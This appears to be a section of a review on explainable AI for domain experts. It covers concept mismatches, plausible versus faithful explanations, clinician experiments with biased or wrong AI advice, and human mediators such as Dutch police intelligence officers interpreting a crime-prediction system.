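- the application domain, such as the lighting, the dust and the speed of the conveyor belt;
- the system domain, such as the computers, the network and software updates;
- the AI domain, such as the training data, the type of model and its accuracy.

One participant imagined a model whose accuracy fell every Monday between 6 and 9 am on one factory computer. The cause could be a new material on the conveyor belt or a change in the computer's settings. A data scientist who saw only the accuracy figures might retrain the model, which might not solve the problem in either case.

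Degen and colleagues found it "somewhat surprising" that AI specialists needed information from the other two domains. One participant pointed out that data scientists aren't experts in the application and should discuss any repair with someone who is. The study also suggests that dividing knowledge into two kinds is a simplification, since a factory engineer who knows circuit boards and a data scientist who knows the model may both be unaware that someone updated the computer.

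In a second round of interviews, eleven of the twelve participants agreed that the content would help a data scientist decide with confidence. This is weak support, because all twelve had helped shape the diagrams and had no working system to try. They also picked the parts they found most helpful, but nearly every part mixed all three domains, so their choices can't show how much each domain mattered. No factory engineers took part, so the study doesn't show what domain experts would need from the same system.

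### Unfamiliar concepts and too much detail

*Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Andrienko, Andrienko and colleagues, 2022) describes two mismatches between explanations and their readers. One is a mismatch of concepts. The paper borrows the example of a rule that assigns a case to class 1 if *x*₁ is above 5, *x*₂ is below 7 and *x*₃ is above 10. An expert may know what all three measurements are and still not see why the rule should hold, even if it is accurate.

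Another of their examples is a weighted sum of systolic and diastolic blood pressure (the upper and lower numbers of a reading). They ask what such a sum could mean. A third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic is a standard estimate of mean arterial pressure, about 93 for a reading of 120 over 80. With other weights, the sum may mean nothing. A data scientist could therefore dismiss a sum as meaningless when a doctor would recognise it at once.

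The other mismatch is the amount of detail. A person can follow any one branch of a decision tree with hundreds of nodes, but can't take in the whole tree. The fishing-boat forest had 9,515 rules even after the researchers had cleaned them up.

Each mismatch has to be fixed separately. Cutting the 9,515 rules to ten wouldn't explain why any of the ten should hold, and renaming the features in sailors' terms would still leave 9,515 rules. The heart-care professionals mentioned earlier understood a two-condition rule immediately but thought it too simple, which suggests that a designer can also simplify too much.

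Afroogh and colleagues use the term "knowledge gap" for a similar problem, the disconnect between AI scientists' technical expertise and users' domain knowledge. Pathologists classify tissue by its structure, using agreed medical criteria. A heatmap shows them which regions influenced the model's output but not which criterion the tissue met, so they may fill in a reason of their own. Similarly, a heatmap that highlights a lesion on a mammogram doesn't help a radiologist who has already found the lesion and is deciding whether to order a biopsy.

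An inaccurate explanation could still mislead someone with both kinds of knowledge. Afroogh and colleagues call the difference between what an explanation shows and what the model does the "interpretation gap". They also describe a "validation gap" between the correlations a model has found and the causes that doctors need to know. Their critique is a position paper that relies on other people's experiments. They consider the knowledge gap closed only when the model is perfectly interpretable, which is a very high standard, since a doctor usually needs an answer to one question rather than an understanding of the whole model.

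### An explanation in the experts' own terms

Another study, *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), tried to design around the mismatch of concepts. It presented DrugExplorer, a tool for finding new uses for existing drugs. The tool's predictions come from a graph neural network, a model that learns from a network of linked facts about drugs, genes, proteins and diseases. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) still counted only two papers, including the DrugExplorer study, on helping people understand explanations of such models.

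A new drug typically takes 13 to 15 years and two to three billion dollars to develop. Repurposing an existing one can take half the time and a quarter of the money, but each candidate still needs laboratory tests and clinical trials. Experts therefore have to decide which predictions are worth pursuing.

The team's first prototype, for COVID-19, used an explanation method that its AI researchers had supplied. After feedback from domain experts, the team redesigned the tool, partly by asking how an expert would reason about the matter. Wang and colleagues call this reasoning the "domain explanation" and say designers often overlook it. They settled on paths, which are chains of known links from a drug to a disease. The tool can show single paths or group paths of the same type, and it helps explain why the model suggested a drug and what else the model makes similar predictions about.

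One path in the paper leads from agalsidase beta, an enzyme used as a drug, through two other diseases and another drug to Wolman disease, a rare inherited disorder. Three of its four links connect a drug to a disease it treats, and the other connects two diseases, one of which is a form of the other. A pharmacologist can read this path without knowing anything about neural networks, and can also see that it contains no gene or protein, so it doesn't explain how the drug would work in the body.

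Putting an explanation in familiar terms thus makes it easier to criticise, but may also make it too easy to believe, because a chain of drugs and diseases looks like a medical argument. *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* warns that part of a network can strongly influence a prediction and still make no pharmacological sense, for instance because it reverses cause and effect or involves the wrong tissue. An expert who doesn't know that the software selected paths for their influence on the model could mistake a path for evidence that the drug works.

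### Whether experts need evidence about the case instead

Perhaps experts don't need to know more about the model because what they really want is evidence about the patient. Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, observed seven radiologists and six trainees as they explained 12 chest X-rays to other practitioners. The explanations tended to move through these steps:

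1. Point to a region of the image, such as a blob in one lung.
2. Name the finding. The hazy shape suggests a "ground glass opacity", a cloudy patch.
3. Say what the finding might mean, such as an infection like COVID-19.
4. Suggest what to do next, such as ordering a CT scan.

The radiologists said how sure they were and mentioned alternatives, for example that the patch might be a fault in the image. A typical AI system gives a heatmap, a diagnosis and a probability, but not the reasoning that connects the highlighted region to the diagnosis.

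Kaufman and Kirsh argue that AI explanations should follow the same steps as the radiologists' explanations. They didn't build or test software that does this, so their study shows how radiologists convince each other but not whether they would do better with such software. An AI model may also respond to patterns in the pixels that have no medical name. Software could write a convincing argument for pneumonia even though the model had relied on a hospital's marks at the edge of the film. The argument might help a doctor decide about the patient, but it would hide the fault in the model.

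The hospital studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed partly support this diagnosis. In two, staff said they cared about the output, not the model. One resident physician wanted to know which factors and values to look at, and why, but not how the algorithm worked. In eight studies, staff wanted information they could act on, such as which risk factors they could change. But in two others, some participants wanted to understand the model as a whole, and in one of these, they were the people who already knew more about predictive modelling.

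Staff in nine of the 16 studies used or wanted explanations to check the model's output. Checking it requires both evidence about the patient and some knowledge of what information the model used. In one study, physicians saw a severity score that software had calculated from a chest X-ray. The screen also showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and the physicians wrongly assumed that these had gone into the score. A physician who made that mistake could count the same laboratory result twice, first as part of the score and then as a separate reason for concern.

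The review counts studies rather than people, and most of the tools were still in development. Its findings also describe what staff said they wanted, and a doctor who has never been misled by a chart may see no reason to learn how it works.

### Building models from domain concepts

If the difficulty lies in translating a model into an expert's terms, developers could build the model from those terms instead. Andrienko and colleagues recommend "informed machine learning", in which developers give the software both data and existing knowledge, such as an equation, a set of logical rules or a diagram of known probabilities. They also propose that the explanation software should learn the experts' concepts, but in 2022 they knew of no system that did so.

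Some drug-repurposing models already work this way. *molIEreVIS* describes methods that derive each candidate directly from explicit paths in a network of known facts, so there is no separate explanation that could be inaccurate. In DrugExplorer, separate software works out which paths influenced a neural network, and it might identify the wrong ones.

This approach still requires combining the two kinds of knowledge. Domain experts have to supply the concepts, and someone who understands models has to build them in. But they do this once, during development, rather than every time a doctor reads a chart, which could save a lot of effort if thousands of people use the model. The approach doesn't help a hospital that has already bought a different model.

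A model built on familiar concepts can still be hard to read. The fishing-boat features all describe a boat's speed, course or distance from port, but one has a misleading name and the forest that uses them has thousands of rules. Restricting a model to established concepts might also make it less accurate. A radiology model that used only findings radiologists have named would be easier for doctors to question, but it couldn't use any helpful pattern that nobody has named yet.

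## Judging whether the model is right

A doctor who sees a model's prediction has to accept it, reject it, or hold off and check. Explanations are supposed to help with this choice.

Doctors can over-rely on a model by following it when its answer is worse than their own, or under-rely on it by ignoring it when its answer is better. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) used these definitions in a study of ultrasound scans. Researchers have to count both mistakes, because a doctor who just trusts the model more will under-rely less and over-rely more. If the model is usually right, that doctor's average accuracy will go up even though they are no better at spotting the model's errors.

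### Plausible and faithful explanations

A faithful explanation accurately reflects what the model does, while a plausible one agrees with what the reader already believes. From the screen alone, a doctor can judge only plausibility. Here are four made-up cases in which a model predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a heatmap shows what it supposedly relied on:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
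| Plausible | The heatmap highlights a cloudy patch in the lung, and the model did use it. But the patch is an old scar, so the prediction is wrong. | The heatmap highlights the lung, but the model relied on a hospital's marks at the edge of the film. |
| Implausible | The heatmap highlights the hospital's marks, and the model did use them. | The heatmap highlights the shoulder, but the model used a patch in the lung that really is pneumonia. |

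A heatmap helps identify a bad model only when it accurately shows what the model relied on and that evidence makes no medical sense. A heatmap that highlights an old scar can be accurate and medically plausible even though the model's pneumonia diagnosis is wrong. If the heatmap highlights the shoulder, a sensible doctor might reject a correct prediction.

A prediction may be right even when a heatmap shows that the model is bad. If the model relies on marks from a hospital that treats many pneumonia patients, it will often be correct about those patients. The doctor has learned that the model is unsafe to use elsewhere, but still has to work out what is wrong with this patient.

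A bad model can also produce a plausible heatmap. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, warns that a hip-fracture model can "look explainable" while relying on things that merely tend to accompany fractures.

### What experts can notice

Experts can catch some faults that a lay user would miss. Suppose a SHAP chart has a very long bar labelled "creatinine: 177". A cardiologist would know that no patient has 177 mg/dL, and might guess that the laboratory had reported the result in micromoles per litre, which would make it about 2.0 mg/dL. The explanation helps here mainly because it shows the value that went into the model.

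An expert may also recognise a proxy, which is a feature that stands in for something else. A radiologist who sees a pneumonia model respond to thin bones could work out that they are a proxy for age. Experts can also notice flaws in the training data, as the mushroom experts did when they objected that edibility depends on the species.

A feature that seems strange can still be useful. Room temperature, for example, can help a model correct for a faulty instrument. Several participants in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* said the features listed as important didn't seem physiologically plausible. Those features may have reflected a fault in the model or a real pattern the participants didn't know about. An expert who rejected every unfamiliar pattern would lose one of the main benefits of using a model.

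### When agreement looks like proof

Agreement with medical knowledge is evidence for a model only if a faulty model would be less likely to show it. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, the agreement was very weak evidence. The five clinicians gave their highest average rating, 4.60, to how well the leading features matched clinical experience. These features included weight regain, body mass index and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. The clinicians gave their lowest average rating, 3.60, to how easy the SHAP summary plot was to interpret.

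The study counted patients as in remission if their HbA1c had stayed below 6.5% for at least three months without glucose-lowering drugs. The main model's inputs included the patient's current HbA1c, so they already contained part of the answer. Any clinician would expect HbA1c to matter, but it would matter in this model even if the model were useless for predicting how a new patient will do after surgery.

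The researchers tested how much the model depended on such information. They used the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient in remission than to a random patient who isn't (guessing gives 0.5). The AUC was 0.889 with all the features and 0.760 without those closely tied to the outcome. The best model that used only information from before surgery reached 0.707. The high rating therefore shows only that five people at one institution found the list of features familiar. They may not have been able to tell the model with the leaked answer from one without it.

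One patient's chart is also odd. It gives a 24% probability of remission to a 27-year-old who took no diabetes tablets and had an HbA1c of 5.5%. The study describes this as "persisting hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar), but 5.5% is normal, and if the result was current, the patient seems to have been in remission. The chart's base value is 38.5%, which is closer to the share of patients not in remission (37%) than to the share in remission (63%). The chart might therefore show the probability of *not* being in remission, though there could be other reasons for the mismatch. A doctor could notice the normal blood test, but would need to know what a base value is to suspect that the chart was reversed. The clinicians' reported comments don't mention either problem, though one endocrinologist warned that colleagues without data science training might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the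 size of a clinical effect.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Researchers have to show experts a bad model to find out whether they can spot it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experiment of this kind, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and then judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

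Participants saw two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. About half of them, chosen at random, also got heatmaps with the predictions. Without AI, they got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. The table shows how many percentage points that figure rose or fell with each kind of help:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
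|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions caused an eleven-point drop, and the heatmaps recovered only about two of those points. That gain could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A moderate benefit is still possible, but the heatmaps clearly didn't reverse the whole drop.

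Malcom and Smith describe the bias in more detail in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university. One model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. The heatmaps faithfully explained a bad model, which is when they should be most useful. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". Diagnostic accuracy alone can't show whether the participants failed to notice that the highlighting was in the wrong place, or noticed but didn't realise that it was a warning.

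### Later experiments with wrong advice

A later experiment, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), also varied the quality of the explanations. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both added. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was.

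Written explanations led to significant over-reliance on the AI, though less when participants also had the heatmap. When the AI was wrong, a factually correct explanation increased this over-reliance. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanation misled participants into agreeing. In another, it wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanation helped participants notice the error. When the AI was right, a poor explanation lowered participants' accuracy.

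So participants seem to have used the quality of the explanation as a sign of whether the AI was right. That works only if bad explanations tend to accompany bad predictions. An explanation can also be factually correct without being faithful, since every statement it makes about an X-ray can be true even if the model used none of the features mentioned.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students looked for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. They judged each image first without AI help, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, the qualified radiographers' accuracy fell from 68.6% to 65.5% after the heatmap and 64.3% after the diagnosis. The students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 53.3% and then 49.4%. When the AI was right, average accuracy across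 both groups stayed at 49.2% after the heatmap and rose to 62.6% after the diagnosis.

So the heatmap alone didn't help, even when the AI was right. These figures are rough, because each participant saw only three examinations and 43% of participants used a mobile phone. Everyone saw the heatmap before the diagnosis, so the experiment didn't test whether a heatmap helps people judge a diagnosis they have already seen.

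Nicolson and colleagues had nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the scan with parts of training images. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second drop could easily be due to chance. The participants relied on the model appropriately in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could also be due to chance.

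Participants varied widely around these averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate, and nothing the researchers had asked about beforehand, including experience, predicted which ones. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so participants who always copied it would have beaten the group average. Because the model was so accurate, the study offers little evidence about the dangers of copying a bad one.

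Two experiments from August 2026 examined wrong predictions more closely. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw blood cells that a model had classified, and the model's uncertainty scores. They agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Explanations of the uncertainty then reduced their confidence in wrong predictions with high uncertainty scores. The study doesn't report the same improvement for wrong predictions with low scores, which are the hardest errors to catch.

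The other experiment tested sources rather than charts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone and again after seeing an AI's answer with links to medical literature. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought that at least one did.

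This difference is striking, but the researchers didn't assign the supporting sources at random. The physicians judged the support themselves, and someone already half persuaded by an answer may be more likely to see support for it. Also, no group saw the AI's answers without sources, so the experiment can't show how many of the 15 lost answers the sources caused.

### How much familiarity helps

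*Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) tested how familiarity affects error detection in 96 English speakers recruited online. Participants judged whether a model had correctly read handwritten numerals, some of them ordinary digits and others from Kannada, a language of southern India. The explanation for each reading was three similar images from the training data. The model misread 9 of the 21 numerals in each set.

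Participants identified 77% of the errors with ordinary digits but only 43% with Kannada numerals. They recognised almost 100% of the correct readings for ordinary digits and 90% for Kannada. So unfamiliarity mainly made it harder to notice errors. Even so, participants rated the explanations of wrong Kannada readings 3.71 out of 5 for helpfulness.

Everyone in this experiment saw explanations, so it shows how familiarity affects people who have them, but not whether familiarity changes their effect. Ford and Keane describe an earlier experiment that had a comparison group without examples, though it used only ordinary digits. People who saw similar examples still recognised the model's errors, but rated them as less wrong than people without examples did. Explanations may therefore make an error look more acceptable even to someone who knows the subject well.

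Professional experience also only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly and the very experienced ones 45.5%. The suggestions came without explanations, so the experiment shows how strongly a suggestion alone can influence an expert.

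The order of the cases may matter too. Bergomi and colleagues showed their clinicians the correct predictions first, to avoid discouraging them from using the explanations. That may be one reason the clinicians later accepted most of the wrong predictions.

Explanations seem to both help and mislead less experienced people more. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts didn't benefit significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, but experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

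### The white box paradox

Explanations meant to make an opaque "black box" model transparent can cause new errors. *Painting the black box white* (2022), a study of 44 cardiology residents and specialists reading electrocardiograms, calls this risk the "white box paradox". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) divides it into two cases. A poor explanation can discourage the user from following correct advice, and a persuasive one can convince the user that wrong advice is right.

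There is some direct evidence for the second case. *Proto-Caps* describes a test in which six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with a model's prediction alone or with explanations added. The explanations improved their accuracy when the model was right and tended to increase wrong diagnoses when it wasn't. The radiologists said the explanations matched their own diagnostic criteria, which may be why they were persuasive. Kayser and colleagues found similar over-reliance with written explanations in a much larger group.

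Other results go against the paradox. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians with the biased model did slightly better with heatmaps than without them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a study in which heatmaps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than the AI's output alone, and argues that explanations can help experts tell right outputs from wrong ones. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces, explanations were associated with a larger drop in confidence when the AI was wrong and a larger rise when it was right. Good explanations should have both effects, but the figures were highly uncertain.

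*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when explanations were added. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The higher average doesn't show whether explanations helped them spot more of the AI's errors, because the improvement might come from accepting more of its correct answers.

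*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separated these two effects. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could be due to chance. Participants made better decisions overall but showed no sign of having become better at telling good advice from bad.

How much this matters depends on how often the model is right. If a share $q$ of its predictions are correct, and explanations add $a$ percentage points to how often people follow correct advice and $b$ points to how often they follow wrong advice, the change in accuracy on a yes-or-no task is

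$$qa-(1-q)b.$$

If we take the figures above at face value, $a$ is 4.7 and $b$ is 2.3. Explanations would then add 4.0 points with a model that is right 90% of the time, and subtract 0.2 points with one that is right only 30% of the time. Explanations that only make people trust the model more can therefore look good in a trial of an accurate model. Few hospitals would knowingly use a model that was right 30% of the time, but one that is accurate on average can be that bad for a particular group, such as patients over 80.

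There is fairly strong evidence that explanations fail to protect experts from wrong advice, but the evidence that they make experts worse at resisting it is mixed, and the effect probably depends on the type of explanation. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording a clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that researchers can count both harmful and useful changes of mind. Comparing those counts with and without explanations, separately for right and wrong predictions, would directly test whether explanations make experts more likely to follow wrong advice.

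## What human mediators do

Most participants in the experiments with wrong advice had only the information on the screen. In a workplace, a doctor may be able to ask a colleague who knows the model, and who might point out that a heatmap highlights the wrong part of an X-ray. How much the doctor learns depends on what the colleague does.

### Six jobs

A mediator is someone who knows the model or the tool and helps a domain expert interpret its output. Mediators do at least six different jobs, often within a few minutes of each other:

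| Job | Example with a SHAP chart | What the doctor still has when the mediator leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the tool | Opens the right patient's chart | The chart, but perhaps not the skill to find the next one |
| Explaining the display | "Bars to the right raise the estimated risk" | The ability to read other charts of this kind |
| Translating terms | "The base value is the average prediction" | A word the doctor can use again |
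| Choosing the next question | "Look at the ICE curve before you assume that more creatinine is worse" | An answer about this patient, and a habit if the doctor sees why the question mattered |
| Warning about limits | "This bar doesn't show what treatment would do" | A conclusion to avoid, and probably less confidence |
| Vouching for the result | "We tested this model, and you can rely on it" | Confidence |

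A mediator has improved a doctor's understanding if the doctor can later answer a new question about a chart without help. Explaining, translating and warning can all improve understanding. Choosing the next question does so only if the doctor learns how to choose, and operating the tool mostly saves time. This classification is based on reasoning, not on an experiment that varied one job at a time.

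A mediator who vouches for a model only makes the doctor more confident in it, though that confidence may be justified. If the mediator knows that a hospital has tested the model on thousands of patients, the doctor has a good reason to rely on it in general. But this assurance applies equally to the model's right and wrong predictions, so it can't help the doctor tell them apart.

Mediators in companies seem to do a lot of vouching. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) found in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* that people in different roles often work together to interpret a model, and often want to build trust between colleagues as well as in the model.

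Mediators can also choose explanations to persuade. *Pyreal* (2023), which presents software for producing explanations, calls the people who select and adjust explanations for others "bridges". In its example, an estate agent uses a model of house prices to decide what opening offer to recommend, then picks the explanations she thinks will help justify the offer to her clients. She might pick the most informative ones, but she has a reason to leave out any that make the offer look doubtful.

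### The liaison

*Bridging the gap of domain and visualization experts with a Liaison* (Simon, Mittelstädt and colleagues, 2015) describes a mediator who mainly translates between the two groups. The liaison knows both the experts' field and visualisation, and works on projects to design new charts. This work doesn't involve reading model explanations, but the problem of two groups with different vocabularies is much the same.

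Their main example is a project in molecular biology. Biologists asked for a way to inspect genes whose data might be poor, so the visualisation team built small line charts with filters. The biologists found the charts intuitive but seemed disappointed, and the team couldn't work out why. Then a doctoral student with a degree in bioinformatics joined. She realised that the biologists wanted to search a huge dataset for patterns, and that data quality was only part of this. The team discarded the line charts and built a different system.

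A liaison has several tasks during such a project:

- finding out what the experts' problem is, including parts they don't mention;
- learning how they think about it;
- restating it in general terms that the visualisation team can work with;
- checking the team's designs against the original problem;
- analysing real data together with the experts when the team evaluates the result.

Knowing the experts' language helps with all of these. One biologist wanted to put a group of genes "in synteny to look for operons". The liaison understood this as a request to arrange the genes in chromosome order, so that neighbours with the same pattern would stand out. Simon and colleagues also expect a liaison to be useful in pair analytics and to save time for experts who can't attend many meetings.

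A liaison can be a domain expert who learns about visualisation, a visualisation expert who learns the domain, or someone who starts in a mixed subject such as bioinformatics. In biology, the visualisation expert may never learn enough to see how complicated the problem is, while the biologist may understand the problem well but fail to see which parts of it a new chart could solve.

Simon and colleagues warn that a liaison can suppress other people's ideas, because nobody else in the room can challenge a claim about what biologists need. They suggest that the rest of the team present their ideas first. The liaison also reduces direct contact between the two groups, so a misunderstanding may go unnoticed and ruin the project. They recommend checking every interpretation with the domain experts, which uses up some of the time the liaison was supposed to save. A liaison who learns too much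 about the domain may also keep finding new complications and never settle on a problem small enough to solve.

All of this evidence comes from the team's own experience, and the liaison in the main example was the paper's first author. She also joined after the first design had failed, when any newcomer might have asked better questions.

Ferreira and Monteiro's early study of a development team, *Do ML Experts Discuss Explainability for AI Systems?* (2020), offers some independent support. They recorded two brainstorming sessions at an industrial laboratory that was building a machine-learning tool for geoscientists, who would use it to interpret seismic data (images of underground rock layers) in the search for oil and gas. Eleven people took part, including a facilitator, and nobody had asked them to talk about explanations.

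Ferreira and Monteiro picked out 25 remarks related to explaining the tool from three and a half hours of talk. Thirteen came from the three people with long experience of machine learning who had also worked with seismic data. If all ten people other than the facilitator had contributed equally, those three would have made seven or eight. Ferreira and Monteiro don't report how much each person talked overall, so the three may have talked more about everything.

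The study is now mainly of historical interest. It suggests that people who know both fields think more about what users will need explained, but not that they explain it well. No geoscientist from an oil company took part, and the participants sometimes disagreed about who the user would be. One proposed a report like those programmers use, which would suit a user much like himself.

### Intelligence officers in the Dutch police

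The most detailed account of mediators in a workplace comes from research on the Dutch police. *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of "intelligence officers" who had to translate the output of a crime-prediction system for police managers. Waardenburg's doctoral thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), gives a longer account, based on 565 hours of observation and 33 interviews.

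The system, called CAS, divides a map into squares 125 metres wide and the week into four-hour blocks. It colours the squares where crimes such as burglary are most likely. It doesn't explain its predictions, so the intelligence officers had less information to interpret than a doctor with a SHAP chart.

Before CAS, these officers had searched police databases on behalf of colleagues, a job with little status. After a trial of the system, evaluators proposed that they also update the predictions, add local information and find out why CAS predicted each crime. The data scientists who built CAS thought the officers could do this without learning how CAS worked.

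At first the officers just passed the predictions on. A week has 42 four-hour blocks and CAS covered four types of crime, so they had to select a block from a menu 168 times to make one weekly list. According to one officer, doing this well took a day or two. The managers found the lists too long and tended to ignore them.

The officers then tried to find out why a square turned red. One explained that if a square is red because of many past burglaries, the police can send a patrol, but if it is red because the residents are wealthy, the police should warn them to improve their locks. The officers asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons, but received only a list of the model's variables. One officer said that even the top three reasons would help.

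The data scientists replied that the model was too complicated for this. That is surprising, because Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman (2018), in *Hotspots and blind spots*, describe CAS as a logistic regression with 50 variables. This kind of model multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{50}x_{50},$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance of a crime. The contribution of variable $i$, compared with an average square, is $b_i(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$. If the police were still using this type of model, software could have listed the three largest contributions for every red square. The list wouldn't have given the evaluators the causes they had asked for, but the officers would have had their top three.

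Without it, they looked for clues in the police records and found what seems to be a flaw. CAS often predicted burglaries in the morning. Someone who leaves home at 8:00 and returns to a broken window at 18:00 can report only that the burglary happened in between. The officers worked out that CAS used the start of this period, so it would record this burglary at 8:00. If every hour is equally likely, there is only a 40% chance that the burglary happened before noon. When the officers suggested another calculation, the data scientists insisted that theirs was the only scientifically proven one. The officers also reported predictions of car burglaries in areas closed to cars, and a data scientist answered that the place was in fact a car park.

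Since they couldn't explain the predictions, the officers began to edit them:

- They guessed at reasons, and added details that might be relevant, such as old locks or a nearby centre for former prisoners.
- They added possible suspects from police databases.
- They deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as burglaries in places that had had none the week before.
- They cut the weekly list from an average of 28 time blocks to five, and from 56 locations to two.

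The managers liked the shorter lists and invited the officers to their meetings. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, and the managers credited much of the drop to the algorithm. Waardenburg notes that criminals may have been moving to cybercrime anyway. Even if police work caused the drop, the managers were acting on a small selection of the predictions, which the officers had chosen and rewritten.

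In the end the officers stopped translating. They had a spreadsheet tool built that summarised past crimes without any machine learning, and used it to decide where the problems were. Some still looked at CAS afterwards to see whether it supported their judgement. Their advice shrank to a single slide that didn't mention its source. The managers mostly followed it and never noticed the change.

An ethnography can't show whether the officers' own judgements were better than the predictions. The judgements may well have been better, since the officers used more sources than CAS and had found the problem with burglary times. But the managers thought they were following an algorithm, so they had no way to compare the officers' judgements with the predictions.

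Police officers on the street also grew more confident, but not because they understood more. The 2018 paper describes a briefing in which CAS had predicted a high level of nuisance and an intelligence officer had added a suspect by hand. Several police officers objected that the suspect was a much more serious criminal and that watching him for nuisance was ridiculous. The commander replied that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link, and the discussion ended. In another case, two intelligence officers recommended new locations over the usual ones partly because they thought their colleagues would find them less boring. The police officers thought such choices came from a system too complex for them to question.

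The officers on the street had good local knowledge but set it aside because someone had vouched for the result. Other professions may react differently. Waardenburg notes that police managers wanted short instructions, while radiologists might want as much evidence as possible. The study also covers only one strongly hierarchical organisation, where the mediators had no explanation tool and little help from the people who built the model. It shows what can happen under those conditions, but not how often mediators elsewhere replace a model's output with their own.

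### Thirteen philosophers and a language model

Mediators who know the technique can face a different problem, as a workshop in *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) shows. Thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research learned to use the "logit lens", a technique for looking inside a language model. They were closer to lay users than to domain experts, because philosophy doesn't cover how such models work.

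A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts its internal state into a score for every word or word piece that could come next. The logit lens does the same conversion after each earlier layer, so a reader can see which words the state is closest to at that point. It shows what information is present at a layer, but not whether the model later uses it.

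The students worked through a tutorial, then tried questions of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found behaviour that might be interesting. One wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers, and gave the model the pairs man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress, followed by "pilot". "Steward" ranked highly in several layers, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

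That result is curious, but it came from one prompt, and the student was "not sure" how to draw firm conclusions from it about the model in general. To say anything about stereotypes, the student would have had to try many occupations, vary the order of the pairs and decide in advance what would count as a stereotype. Lincroft and colleagues found that the students could ask questions and write single prompts but struggled to design experiments. They needed more help with choosing the next question, one of the six jobs.

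Explaining seems to have worked better. Many students were confused to see a prediction after every word of the prompt, not only at the end. An unplanned discussion of this took up much of the session, and one student called it "really, really helpful". A printed tutorial could have covered the same point, but only if its writers had known it would confuse people.

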